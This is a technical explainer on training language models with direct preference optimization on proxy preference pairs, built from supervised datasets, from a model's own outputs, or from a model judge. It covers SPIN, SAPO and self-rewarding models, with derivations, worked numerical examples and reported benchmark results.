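# Training with DPO on preference pairs built from supervised data and a model's own outputs

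## What DPO learns from, and where the pairs can come from

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example has a prompt and two answers, a chosen answer marked better and a rejected answer marked worse. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind the first widely used chatbots. In the original method, people compare the answers. Because that is slow and expensive, many developers now order the answers by something else, such as where they came from or another model's scores. A pair ordered this way is a proxy pair.

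*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) includes an example prompt that asks which form of transport is most popular among commuters in Southampton, a port city in the south of England. One answer disclaims having current data, names buses as the historical favourite and adds that the city has good trains and taxis. The other gives figures of 55% for cars, 23% for public transport, 12% for bikes and 10% for walking. The example raises the question of who decides which answer is better.

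Nobody judged which of these two answers was better. The bus answer is chosen because it came from a dataset of example answers, and the car answer is rejected because the model in training wrote it. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model made up the percentages, which seems fair. But *Travel to work, England and Wales*, a release from Britain's Office for National Statistics on the 2021 census, lists driving as the most common way to travel to work and gives buses, minibuses and coaches 4.2% of workers. Those figures are national, and Southampton may differ. Still, the chosen answer is more cautious but quite possibly wrong on the one thing the prompt asked. A reader who wanted to know how people get to work might therefore prefer the car answer, although one who minds invented numbers would keep the order.

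### Example answers and human comparisons

DPO usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts with example answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers. The SFT loss for one example is minus the logarithm of the model's probability of the example answer, so training makes that answer more probable, word by word. SFT never shows the model an answer marked as bad, so it provides no direct information about which of the model's own behaviors to remove.

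Comparisons provide that information. In the standard procedure, the developer samples two answers to the same prompt from the SFT model and asks a person to pick the better one. Rafailov and colleagues note that these comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, since a person can recognise a good answer without being able to write it.

Preference labels can still be expensive, and the published figures for time and money vary a great deal with the task. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took a little under a minute per judgement on ordinary helpfulness and harmlessness items. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds, with deliberately difficult questions and two long answers to read. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,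 Lambert (2025) estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars a prompt, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent.

Time may be the tighter limit. Skywork had fewer than twenty annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that pace, labeling 62,000 pairs, roughly the size of a preference set that developers often use for DPO, would take five to seven months. Once training has changed the model, a developer who wants comparisons of its current answers needs new labels.

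### From a comparison to a loss

To turn comparisons into training, Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a reward *r*(*x*, *y*), a single number for how good it is, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

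When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being picked. The better answer's chance rises to 73% when its reward is higher by 1, and to 88% when it is higher by 2. Under this model, then, people sometimes pick the worse answer, and they do so more often when the two rewards are close.

The older approach fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the language model's answers, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy, normally of the SFT model as it stood before this stage. A number called beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about this problem: the best possible model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(*r*/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards,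 the formula gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big)$$

Here π is the trained model's probability, π with the subscript "ref" is the reference model's, and *Z*(*x*) is the rescaling factor. That factor is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer, but it depends only on the prompt. In a difference between two answers to the same prompt it cancels. Putting the remaining terms into the Bradley–Terry formula, and taking minus the logarithm of the probability of the observed order, gives the DPO loss for one pair, with *w* for the chosen answer and *l* for the rejected one:

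$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second formula defines an answer's implicit reward as beta times the log of the factor by which the answer's probability has changed since training began. The reward margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. The logistic function σ turns this margin into the probability that the chosen answer is preferred, and the loss is small when that probability is high. With a larger beta, the same change in probability changes the implicit reward more, so the model can reach a low loss while staying closer to the reference. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.03 to 0.1 as the common range for beta.

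In this example, beta is 0.1. Before training, the model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected answer −40. The reference model gives the same values because the two models are still identical. Both implicit rewards and the margin are therefore zero, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Some steps later, the chosen answer's log-probability is −48 and the rejected answer's is −45. Their implicit rewards are now 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5, so the margin is 0.7 and the loss has fallen to 0.403.

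Developers usually watch reward accuracy during training, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. This pair now counts as a success, even though the model still assigns the rejected answer about twenty times the probability of the chosen one, down from 22,000 times at the start. Reward accuracy measures whether the model has moved in the direction of the labels, not which answer it would give. If the label is wrong, a positive margin means the model has learned the mistake.

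Rafailov and colleagues show that each training step pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down, with the size of the update scaled by σ(−margin). This weight is 0.5 for every pair at the start and has dropped to 0.33 in the example. It stays high for pairs that the model still orders against their labels. The model has more to learn from some of these pairs, but others have the wrong label, and the weight doesn't distinguish between them.

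DPO doesn't take into account why one answer was preferred. It computes the loss from four log-probabilities, beta and a label for which answer was chosen. A pharmacist might reject an answer because it gives a dangerous dose, while a script might order a pair by which file each answer came from. If the four log-probabilities match, both pairs produce the same loss and the same update. Lambert lists variants of DPO that add a required margin or assume that a fixed share of the labels is wrong, but the developer has to supply that extra information.

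Pan and colleagues prove a more general result, which does not need the Bradley–Terry model to be true of the data. If chosen and rejected answers are independent draws for each prompt, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where the fraction compares how often an answer turns up as chosen with how often it turns up as rejected. The exponent makes this severe. With beta at 0.1, an answer that appears twice as often among the chosen as among the rejected gains a factor of 2 to the tenth power, about 1,000, over an answer that appears equally often on both sides. Real training stops well short of that optimum. But the direction of travel depends on frequencies alone, and whatever process sorted the answers into the two piles fixes those frequencies.

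### Three ways to order a pair without people

Proxy pairs differ in how they are labelled. In a source-labelled pair, the preferred answer is chosen by where it came from, without a person or model judging either answer. In a judge-labelled pair, a model has scored the answers or picked between them.

The Southampton pair is source-labelled. It ranks a dataset answer above the model's own, as Chen and colleagues do throughout their method, SPIN. The label means only that one text was in the dataset and the other was not. It agrees with a human comparison only if the dataset's writer answered that prompt better than the current model does. This is usually true for a weak model and a careful dataset, but it becomes doubtful once the model has trained on the same data. It also has to hold again in every later round, because the model changes while the dataset stays the same. It also matters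 who wrote the dataset's answers. Chen and colleagues refer to human-annotated data, but the dialogues in their experiments come from UltraChat, which was generated with OpenAI's models, so their label ranked a commercial model's answer above that of a seven-billion-parameter model.

A developer can instead sample two of the model's own answers and have a model rank them. In self-rewarding training, the model being trained does the ranking. Both answers come from the same model, so the preferred one can't be identified by who wrote it. The label records which answer a particular judge, given particular instructions, scored higher. It can stand in for a human comparison only if the judge agrees with people on such pairs, which can be hard because two samples from one model are often close in quality.

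Judges agree less often when the two responses in a pair are close in quality. Rafailov and colleagues had volunteers compare machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. When the two summaries came from well-matched systems, people agreed with each other 65% of the time and with GPT-4 67% of the time. When one system was clearly worse, the figures were 87% and 85%. On this task, GPT-4's choice predicted a person's choice about as well as another person's did.

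An agreement rate doesn't show whether the disagreements follow a pattern, though. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. If a third of the labels are wrong at random, the errors have no consistent direction, and a large dataset still favors the better answers overall. If they are wrong because the judge favors long answers, the errors all push the model toward length, and more data only reinforces that preference.

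The remaining option is to use a stronger model's answer as the chosen one and a weaker model's answer as the rejected one. Neither answer has to come from the model being trained. Lambert reports that two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were both trained with answers from Qwen 3 32B chosen over answers from Qwen 3 0.6B, which has about a fiftieth of the parameters. Supporters of this approach, known as delta learning, hold that the difference between the answers matters more than which models wrote them. The label again records only the source of each answer, so it matches a human comparison if the larger model is better on that particular prompt as well as on average. When the gap in size is wide, the smaller model rarely gives the better answer. But on an easy question both models may be right, and the pair then records a difference in style that people might not care about or might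 rank the other way.

### Higher scores and human preference

Papers on proxy pairs tend to conflate whether training on the pairs raises benchmark scores with whether the ranking within each pair matches what people would choose. Training on a set of pairs could make a model lay out its arithmetic more carefully, and so raise its mathematics score, even if people would often dispute the labels. Pairs could also match people's taste in tone very well without changing the mathematics score.

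Different substitutes for human preference can give opposite results. In the summary experiment, people preferred DPO's output to that of the reinforcement learning baseline 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 54% of the time when prompted to consider conciseness, but 47% with a plainer prompt, which would have put the baseline ahead. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which uses a language model in place of human annotators, compares ways of selecting pairs on two tests, and randomly selected pairs won one and lost the other by small margins. They gave a larger average gain in a DPO-trained model's score on four benchmarks than the original pairs of UltraFeedback, a widely used AI-labelled dataset (0.046 against 0.037). The original pairs did better when the test was how well a reward model trained on the pairs picked out better answers (0.295 against 0.278).

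DPO can improve a model substantially even when many of its labels are wrong. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) treat the human's and the AI judge's chance of preferring an answer as separate quantities. For a summarization task, they deliberately skewed a judge towards longer summaries until it agreed with their target labels only 63% of the time. DPO with a fifth of the labels from the target source and the rest from the skewed judge still raised the model's win rate against reference summaries from 50% to 72%. Using only target labels raised it to 82%.

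The target labels in that experiment also came from a model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which was the judge for the win rates just given. When Xia and colleagues used a GPT model that had done none of the labelling to judge the same summaries, the advantage of clean labels over the mixture fell from about ten percentage points to five.

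## Pairs of a dataset answer and the model's own answer

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) turns an SFT dataset into preference pairs without comparing answers. It needs the dataset's prompts and answers, and a model that has already gone through SFT. Chen and colleagues designed it for the common case where another pass of SFT over the same data no longer helps and the developer has no preference labels. One round has four steps.

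1. The current model writes one own answer to each prompt in the dataset.
2. The developer pairs it with the dataset answer to the same prompt and marks the dataset answer as chosen.
3. A frozen copy of the current model becomes the reference model, and the model trains on the pairs.
4. The trained model becomes the current model, and the next round starts with new own answers to the same prompts.

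Training uses the DPO loss, to which a pair with reward margin *m* adds ℓ(*m*) = log(1 + e<sup>−*m*</sup>), which equals −log σ(*m*). In the formulas below, π<sub>*t*</sub> is the model at the start of the round, which is also the reference model. Chen and colleagues call beta lambda in their theory but beta in their list of settings. The method differs from ordinary DPO in how it gets its pairs. The reference model generates the rejected answers, so the model and these answers change every round, while the chosen answers stay the same.

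The term "self-play" comes from the game Chen and colleagues use to derive this loss. One player scores texts so that dataset answers get higher scores than the model's own answers, and an opponent writes answers meant to score as well as the dataset's. With a penalty for drifting from the previous model, finding the best opponent is the same problem that underlies DPO. The score therefore equals beta times the log of a probability ratio, and a single training run updates both players. The loss uses the logistic function ℓ because, with a plain difference of scores, training could lower the loss without limit by pushing the scores of the model's own answers toward minus infinity.

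After one round of training, the model answered the Southampton question by saying that it had no access to the latest statistics. It named public transport as the most popular choice and mentioned private cars only at the end. It no longer gave the suspicious percentages or made the probably correct claim that cars came first. Training had moved the model toward both the caution and the likely mistake of the dataset answer.

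### What the best implicit reward measures

A short derivation, which Chen and colleagues give in their appendix, shows why the caution and the mistake came together. Take two possible answers to one prompt, *a* and *b*. The dataset supplies the chosen answer and the model supplies the rejected one, independently of each other. The pair "*a* chosen, *b* rejected" therefore turns up with frequency *A* = π<sub>data</sub>(*a*) × π<sub>*t*</sub>(*b*), and the reverse pair with frequency *B* = π<sub>data</sub>(*b*) × π<sub>*t*</sub>(*a*). If *m* is the implicit reward of *a* minus that of *b*, these two kinds of pair add *A*ℓ(*m*) + *B*ℓ(−*m*) to the expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero puts the minimum at *m* = log(*A*/*B*). The same must hold for every two answers to the prompt, and only one form of reward satisfies that:

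$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt and cancels within a pair. The rest is the log of the ratio between how often the dataset's writers would give this answer and how often the model gives it. The reward is high for answers that are typical of the dataset and rare from the model. Truth and usefulness affect it only through what the writers tend to write. A wrong answer that the writers give twice as often as the model does gets the same reward as a correct answer with the same ratio. An excellent answer that no writer in the dataset would produce gets a very low reward.

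The derivation also assumes that the dataset shows how often each answer to a prompt occurs. But SFT datasets usually have one answer per prompt, so the model can estimate the ratio only from patterns across many prompts, for example that answers about current statistics tend to open with a disclaimer. Patterns of style are among the easiest to learn.

Spreadsheet formulas show the problem clearly because anyone can check them by running them. Xie (2026) points out in *FormulaSPIN* that SUM(A1:A5) and A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 give the same result, but plain SPIN lowers the probability of whichever form the dataset did not use for that prompt. Another example may swap the two forms and so push training in the opposite direction. Xie calls these signals contradictory. By the formula above, they do not quite cancel, and training still pushes the model toward the mix of forms in the dataset. This may be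 harmless, but it is unrelated to correctness.

Xie's remedy is to run each of the model's own answers before using it, a check that isn't possible for most prompts. Xie discards formulas that fail to run or that exactly match the dataset answer. A formula with the wrong result gets full weight as a rejected answer. A formula with the right result in a different form also serves as a rejected answer, because the dataset's forms tend to be shorter and more idiomatic, but its weight is at most 0.25 and rises as wrong results become rarer. The full system, which also uses a vote among several candidate formulas to choose the final answer, beat the SFT model by 6.0 percentage points on correct results and by 6.7 on exact matches with the dataset.

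*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies this difficulty beyond spreadsheets, in the general case where a question has several correct answers and the dataset shows only some of them. It proves that methods that maximise the probability of the dataset answers can fail in this case. A method based on the possible rules for what counts as correct can perform nearly as well as the demonstrator.

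### How far one round moves the model

If training reaches the best implicit reward, the next model follows from it. Chen and colleagues state the result as their Theorem 5.4:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This is Pan and colleagues' formula for the case where the rejected answers come from the reference model. It holds only if the model is flexible enough to represent the result and training reaches the minimum.

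Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The dataset gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, while the model gives each 0.5, so the ratios of dataset to model probability are 1.6 and 0.4. With beta at 1, the new probabilities are proportional to 0.5 × 1.6 and 0.5 × 0.4, so one round moves the model to (0.8, 0.2). With beta at 2, the update uses the square roots of the ratios, and the model reaches only (0.67, 0.33). With beta at 0.5, it uses their squares, and the model overshoots to (0.94, 0.06).

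| Beta | First answer's probability after one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.999999 | practically 0 |

Each round moves the model's log-odds (the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities) by 1/β of the distance to the dataset's log-odds. With β at 2, the remaining distance halves every round. With β at 0.5, the model overshoots by the same distance it had been short, so its probability for one of the answers alternates between 0.94 and 0.50 indefinitely. With β below 0.5, the swings grow.

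Chen and colleagues also prove, in Theorem 5.2, when training can stop changing the model. If the model's distribution already equals the dataset's, the current model minimises the loss for any beta. Any two texts then occur equally often in both orders, so favouring one raises the loss on the reversed pairs by at least as much as it lowers the loss on the others. If the distributions differ, there is some beta for which the current model does not minimise the loss. The proof covers any convex, decreasing loss with a downward slope at zero, such as the hinge loss, provided that some setting of the model's parameters can match the dataset. The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach this point, and in the table, training with the two smallest betas never settles.

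The paper's appendix gives a beta of 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5.0 for the fourth. In theory, training to the optimum with a beta of 0.1 would move the model past the target by nine times the original distance in every round. That didn't happen because each round stopped far short of its optimum. The peak learning rate was at most 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, and two passes over 50,000 pairs in batches of 64 take about 1,560 steps. In practice, much of the limit on how far the model moved came from the learning rate and the number of steps, not from beta as the theory assumes. In the fourth round, with beta at 5.0, even perfect training would have covered only a fifth of the remaining distance. Chen and colleagues raised beta because they judged the model close to convergence and wanted stability.

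They also departed from the theory by adding the previous round's answers to the new ones from the second round on, for 100,000 pairs in all. Half of the rejected answers then came from an older model than the reference, so the formula no longer holds as written. Even a model that matched the dataset exactly would have kept changing in training, moving away from answers the older model had produced too often.

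### The 2024 experiment

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B that had already been through SFT on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 dialogues. They sampled 50,000 prompts from this set and kept only the first exchange of each dialogue. Four rounds took about 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs, with most of the time spent on training and less than a sixth on generating the model's own answers.

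The main measure was the average of six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. Three of these tests appear below: GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). On MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10.

| Round | Beta | Peak learning rate | Average of six tests | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench |
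|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | – | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 1 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | – |

SPIN's pairs raised the average score by five points with no new data, although GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of the rise, and MMLU fell slightly. The scores are old and come from a small model, so they aren't a good reason to choose SPIN today, but they show that such pairs can improve a model.

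The gains shrank each round, from 2.66 points to 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the model approaching its limit, as one would expect from Theorem 5.2. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth before the third round and raised beta fiftyfold before the fourth. Both changes limit how far the model moves in a round, so they may explain part of the slowdown. Results from later re-runs and variants are mixed. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NeMo-Aligner*, reached 7.04 on MT-Bench after a single round from the base Mistral model, while *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) reports steadier progress with a modified loss.

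More SFT did not have the same effect, as one more pass over UltraChat200k lowered the average from 58.14 to 57.23. Extra passes within SPIN's first round stopped helping after about two and never reached the level of the second round, so having the model generate new answers evidently mattered.

At the first step of a round, DPO on these pairs moves the model in the same direction as SFT, on average. The model in training and the reference model are still identical, so every pair has the same weight, and the model's own answers are samples from its current distribution. Lowering the probability of those samples has no effect on average, because the model's probabilities must sum to one, so only the push toward the dataset answers remains. The methods differ only later in the round. By then the model's own answers are out-of-date samples, so lowering their probability does change the model,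 and pairs that the model already orders correctly lose weight. The SFT control doesn't isolate which of these two differences produced the gain.

Chen and colleagues compared SPIN with a model trained from the same SFT checkpoint using ordinary DPO on about 62,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which averaged 61.31. SPIN was half a point behind after one round and ahead after two. When they then ran DPO on those 62,000 pairs starting from the final SPIN model, the average rose further, from 63.16 to 64.05, so the preference pairs evidently contained useful information that the SFT data did not. TruthfulQA rose by about five points, while GSM8K fell by one.

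The experiment doesn't test whether source labels can match human preferences. The UltraChat answers came from OpenAI's models, and GPT-4 rated the answers in the UltraFeedback pairs. GPT-4 also graded MT-Bench, and the leaderboard tests have fixed answer keys. The experiment therefore compared two ways of training on the output of OpenAI's models, and it used no human preferences. Labeling by source was also easy here because a stronger model wrote the chosen answer in every pair.

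The paper's examples include both outcomes. One prompt asks whether an address in Bonn and the old site of the Mathematical Institute are the same place, and supplies a text that makes clear they are not. The SFT model answered yes. After one round of training it still answered yes, and added a false account of the institute moving and changing its name. After two rounds it answered no, as the dataset answer did, so in this case imitating the dataset corrected a mistake.

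In another prompt, the user asks how economic growth in Horsham, a town in southern England, compares with its neighbours. The dataset answer gives a disclaimer about lacking current data and refers the user to official statistics. After three rounds, the model began with a similar disclaimer but then cited a growth forecast of 2.3% a year from a 2019 report by PwC, the accounting firm. Whether or not that report exists, the model had learned to give the disclaimer more reliably than it had learned to hold back figures.

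### The dataset as a ceiling

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of target answers limits the model's performance. They suggest that a target that changes over time could overcome this limit, but they don't develop one. Theorem 5.2 shows the limit clearly, because once the model writes like the dataset, the chosen and rejected answers come from the same distribution and the pairs provide no further information.

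If a model is already better than its dataset, the ceiling makes it worse. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time and the dataset's writers would do so 80% of the time. Wrong answers are then more common in the dataset than in the model's outputs, so they earn a higher reward than correct ones. With beta at 1, a perfectly trained round lowers the model's accuracy to 80%. With beta at 0.5, accuracy falls to 64%. This could easily happen to a developer who pairs a recent model with a dataset from several years ago, and a rising reward accuracy would not reveal the drop.

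The limit applies to the whole distribution of answers, so a model can still beat its dataset on a particular score. In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) trained GPT-2 with SFT on GPT-4's answers to prompts that test harmlessness. GPT-2 then scored higher than GPT-4 on independent reward models. They note that GPT-4 refused some of the test prompts, which may account for part of the result. On helpfulness prompts, where good answers vary more, Gemma 2B, a slightly larger model, scored below GPT-4 after SFT on GPT-4's answers.

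### Reading a reward out of example answers

SPIN's pairs can also be derived by treating an example answer as evidence of what its writer values. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour makes sense. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) connect it with statistical models of choice, which researchers applied early on to how people travel around cities. These models treat a demonstration as a choice from a set of options. They assume that all the options are known, which Zeng and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness. For example, whatever produced the bus answer for Southampton did not reject the car answer, because it never had that answer to compare.

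*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to SFT datasets. It looks for a reward whose optimal model, under the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, gives the dataset answers the highest possible probability. Rejected answers enter when this objective is optimized, because a model's probability for an answer depends on that answer's reward relative to the rewards of all other answers. Raising the probability of a dataset answer therefore means raising its reward and lowering the average reward of the model's own answers, an average the developer estimates from sampled answers. SPIN's comparison between dataset answers and the model's own answers thus follows from fitting a reward to the dataset, without framing training as a game. SPIN is the special case in which the model writes its own answers once per round.

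The reward's advantage over plain SFT depends on the limits placed on it. Li and colleagues give an example with three possible answers that start out equally likely, only one of which appears in the dataset. SFT trained to its optimum gives that answer all the probability. If the reward must lie between 0 and 1 and beta is 1, that answer gets 58% and the other two get 21% each. A limited reward stops the model from discarding answers just because the dataset left them out, which matters when the dataset is small.

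Li and colleagues also tested their methods against human preferences more directly than the SPIN experiment did. They trained on only the chosen answers from a preference dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. On held-out pairs, their two reward-learning methods gave the chosen answers higher probability than the rejected ones, while SFT did the opposite. A reward learned from demonstrations can therefore agree with preference comparisons that weren't used to train it. However, labellers had already picked these demonstrations over other answers, so the dataset's typical answers were ones they preferred, which an ordinary SFT dataset doesn't guarantee.

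Their tests of a faster refresh were less impressive. They had zephyr-7b-sft-full generate new answers several times in each pass over the data, and kept the total amount of training the same. The average score on their version of the leaderboard started at 59.48 and rose to 61.02 with two SPIN rounds, 61.03 with ten refreshes, and 60.25 with sixteen. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, every variant scored within half a point of the SFT model.

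Sun and van der Schaar go through a discriminator, a separate model that estimates whether a text came from the dataset or from the model in training. The best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x) + \pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

and they use log *D* − log(1 − *D*) as the reward. With the best discriminator this is the log of π<sub>data</sub>/π<sub>*t*</sub>, the same quantity as in SPIN. They draw the awkward conclusion themselves: a reward of this kind measures where an answer came from, and it may rest on verb choice or format. The danger is greatest, in their view, for pairs of a dataset answer and an SFT model's answer, which are exactly SPIN's pairs. SFT has already closed much of the gap in quality, so a larger share of the remaining difference is about the source.

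Sun and van der Schaar propose replacing the dataset answers with the SFT model's own answers as the good examples, and using answers from the same model before SFT as the bad ones. Both come from nearly the same network, so superficial differences are smaller. They trained a reward model on each kind of pair and used it to pick the best of several answers. The reward model trained on before-and-after pairs did best among those built from demonstrations. With GPT-4 as judge, its picks for helpfulness beat the SFT model's ordinary answers 93% of the time. Compared with a reward model trained on preference pairs, it did better on harmlessness (42% wins to 23% losses) and worse on helpfulness (32% to 38%). GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

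The plain method, DPO with GPT-4's answers chosen over the untrained model's answers, however, scored higher on both tasks than DPO on the preference dataset. The models were GPT-2 and Gemma 2B, so GPT-4's answer was probably better in nearly every pair, even if it also differed in other ways.

More recent methods try to control which differences the reward can pick up:

- *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) gives the discriminator only features that the developer has selected, so that an answer has to resemble the experts' answers in those respects and no others.
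- *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mixes the sources. Own solutions that reach the expert's final answer count as good examples, and expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors count as bad ones.
- *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a critic alongside the model. The critic reasons in writing before it decides which of two answers is the expert's.

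All of them still treat the expert's answers as the standard. They narrow what "typical of the dataset" means, which can help a good deal when the developer knows which features matter.

### Rewriting one segment of the dataset answer

*Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (SAPO; Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) labels the dataset answer as preferred, as SPIN does, but creates the rejected answer differently. It removes a 256-token segment from the dataset answer, starting at a random point (a token is a word or part of a word). The model writes a replacement from the prompt and the text before the cut, and the rest of the dataset answer follows unchanged. In the paper's example, the dataset answer explains that breaking down the molecule ATP releases energy for the cell's work, while the replacement wrongly describes ATP as a reserve that the cell uses only when other sources run out.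 The two answers differ only in the segment that contains this mistake.

The shared opening cancels in the DPO loss, so training concentrates on the replaced segment and the text after it. This helps when the replacement contains an error, but when the replacement is as good as the original, the preference label is as arbitrary as in SPIN. The closing text was also written to follow the original segment, so it may not fit the replacement, which makes the rejected answer easy to recognise.

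SAPO also trains without separate rounds. A copy of the model, whose parameters are a running average of recent versions, generates the replacements during training. Each new pair goes into a store that holds the latest 2,000 pairs, and training samples the less-used pairs more often. The rejected answers therefore change as the model does, whereas SPIN generates them all before a round begins.

Yin and colleagues tested this on 7,600 dialogues in which GPT-4 Turbo had rated answers from various language models. SPIN and SAPO used only the chosen answers, while ordinary DPO used both. Starting from an SFT version of Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 63.26 on the leaderboard tests, SPIN 64.38 and SAPO 65.21. The paper lists an average of 63.95 for the SFT model, which would mean DPO made it worse, but the six scores in that row average 62.12. On Mistral-7B, SPIN and SAPO scored almost the same, 64.57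 and 64.68.

The rewritten segments seem to have contributed little to this. In a version of the experiment with ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, SAPO's leaderboard average was 67.36 with segments and 67.18 when the model wrote whole rejected answers. Whole answers did better on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions (52.00 against 50.39), and worse on MT-Bench (7.32 against 7.45). The averaged copy and the store made a larger difference. Without them, when the current model wrote the replacements and trained on them immediately, the leaderboard average fell to 65.97 and IFEval to 36.73, although MT-Bench rose slightly to 7.49. In the DPO version on Llama, regularly updating the reference model raised IFEval from 44.34 to 48.28.

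## Pairs of two own answers ranked by a model

A developer can avoid the limits of a fixed dataset by sampling both answers in each pair from the model being trained and using a model to rank them. One round usually has four steps.

1. The current model writes several own answers to each prompt. The methods below use between two and sixteen.
2. A model gives each answer a score.
3. The answer with the highest score becomes the chosen answer and the one with the lowest score becomes the rejected answer. The developer drops the rest.
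4. The model trains on these pairs with DPO, and the next round starts from the result.

This needs prompts but no example answers. Everything then depends on the score, and the methods differ mainly in where they get it.

Pairing the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored widens the gap in quality, but also in anything else that affects the score. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and half of their variance comes from quality and half from length. The best and worst of four answers are then about 2.1 standard deviations apart on average, and the best and worst of sixteen about 3.5. In both cases, half of the average gap comes from quality and half from length. More samples therefore give more reliable labels, but each pair also trains the model more strongly on length.

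### The model as its own judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model being trained score its own answers. They first trained Llama 2 70B with SFT on 3,200 human-written examples from the Open Assistant dataset and 1,630 examples of judging answers. To make the judging examples, they had a model evaluate answers that people had already ranked and kept the evaluations that agreed with the human order, so the method used a small amount of human preference data at the start.

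In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times, and the developers averaged the scores. The judging prompt awards up to five points: one for relevance, one for covering a substantial part of the question, one for answering its basic elements usefully, one for being comprehensive, well organised and "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", and one for expert quality. The fourth point partly rewards style, and comprehensive answers tend to be long. The prompt also tells the judge to use web search, which the model didn't have.

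The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.94% of comparisons after SFT, 15.38% after a round of DPO on 3,964 pairs, and 20.44% after a second round on 6,942. It didn't improve in mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues infer that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. The training also used an outside judge, Claude 2, to compare successive checkpoints and determine when to stop.

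Papers disagree about whether the judge changes over the rounds. Yuan and colleagues report that their model also became better at ranking answers. *IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge in this method as static because the training targets only the answers. But the judge and the writer share all their parameters, so every DPO update also changes the judge and could make it better or worse.

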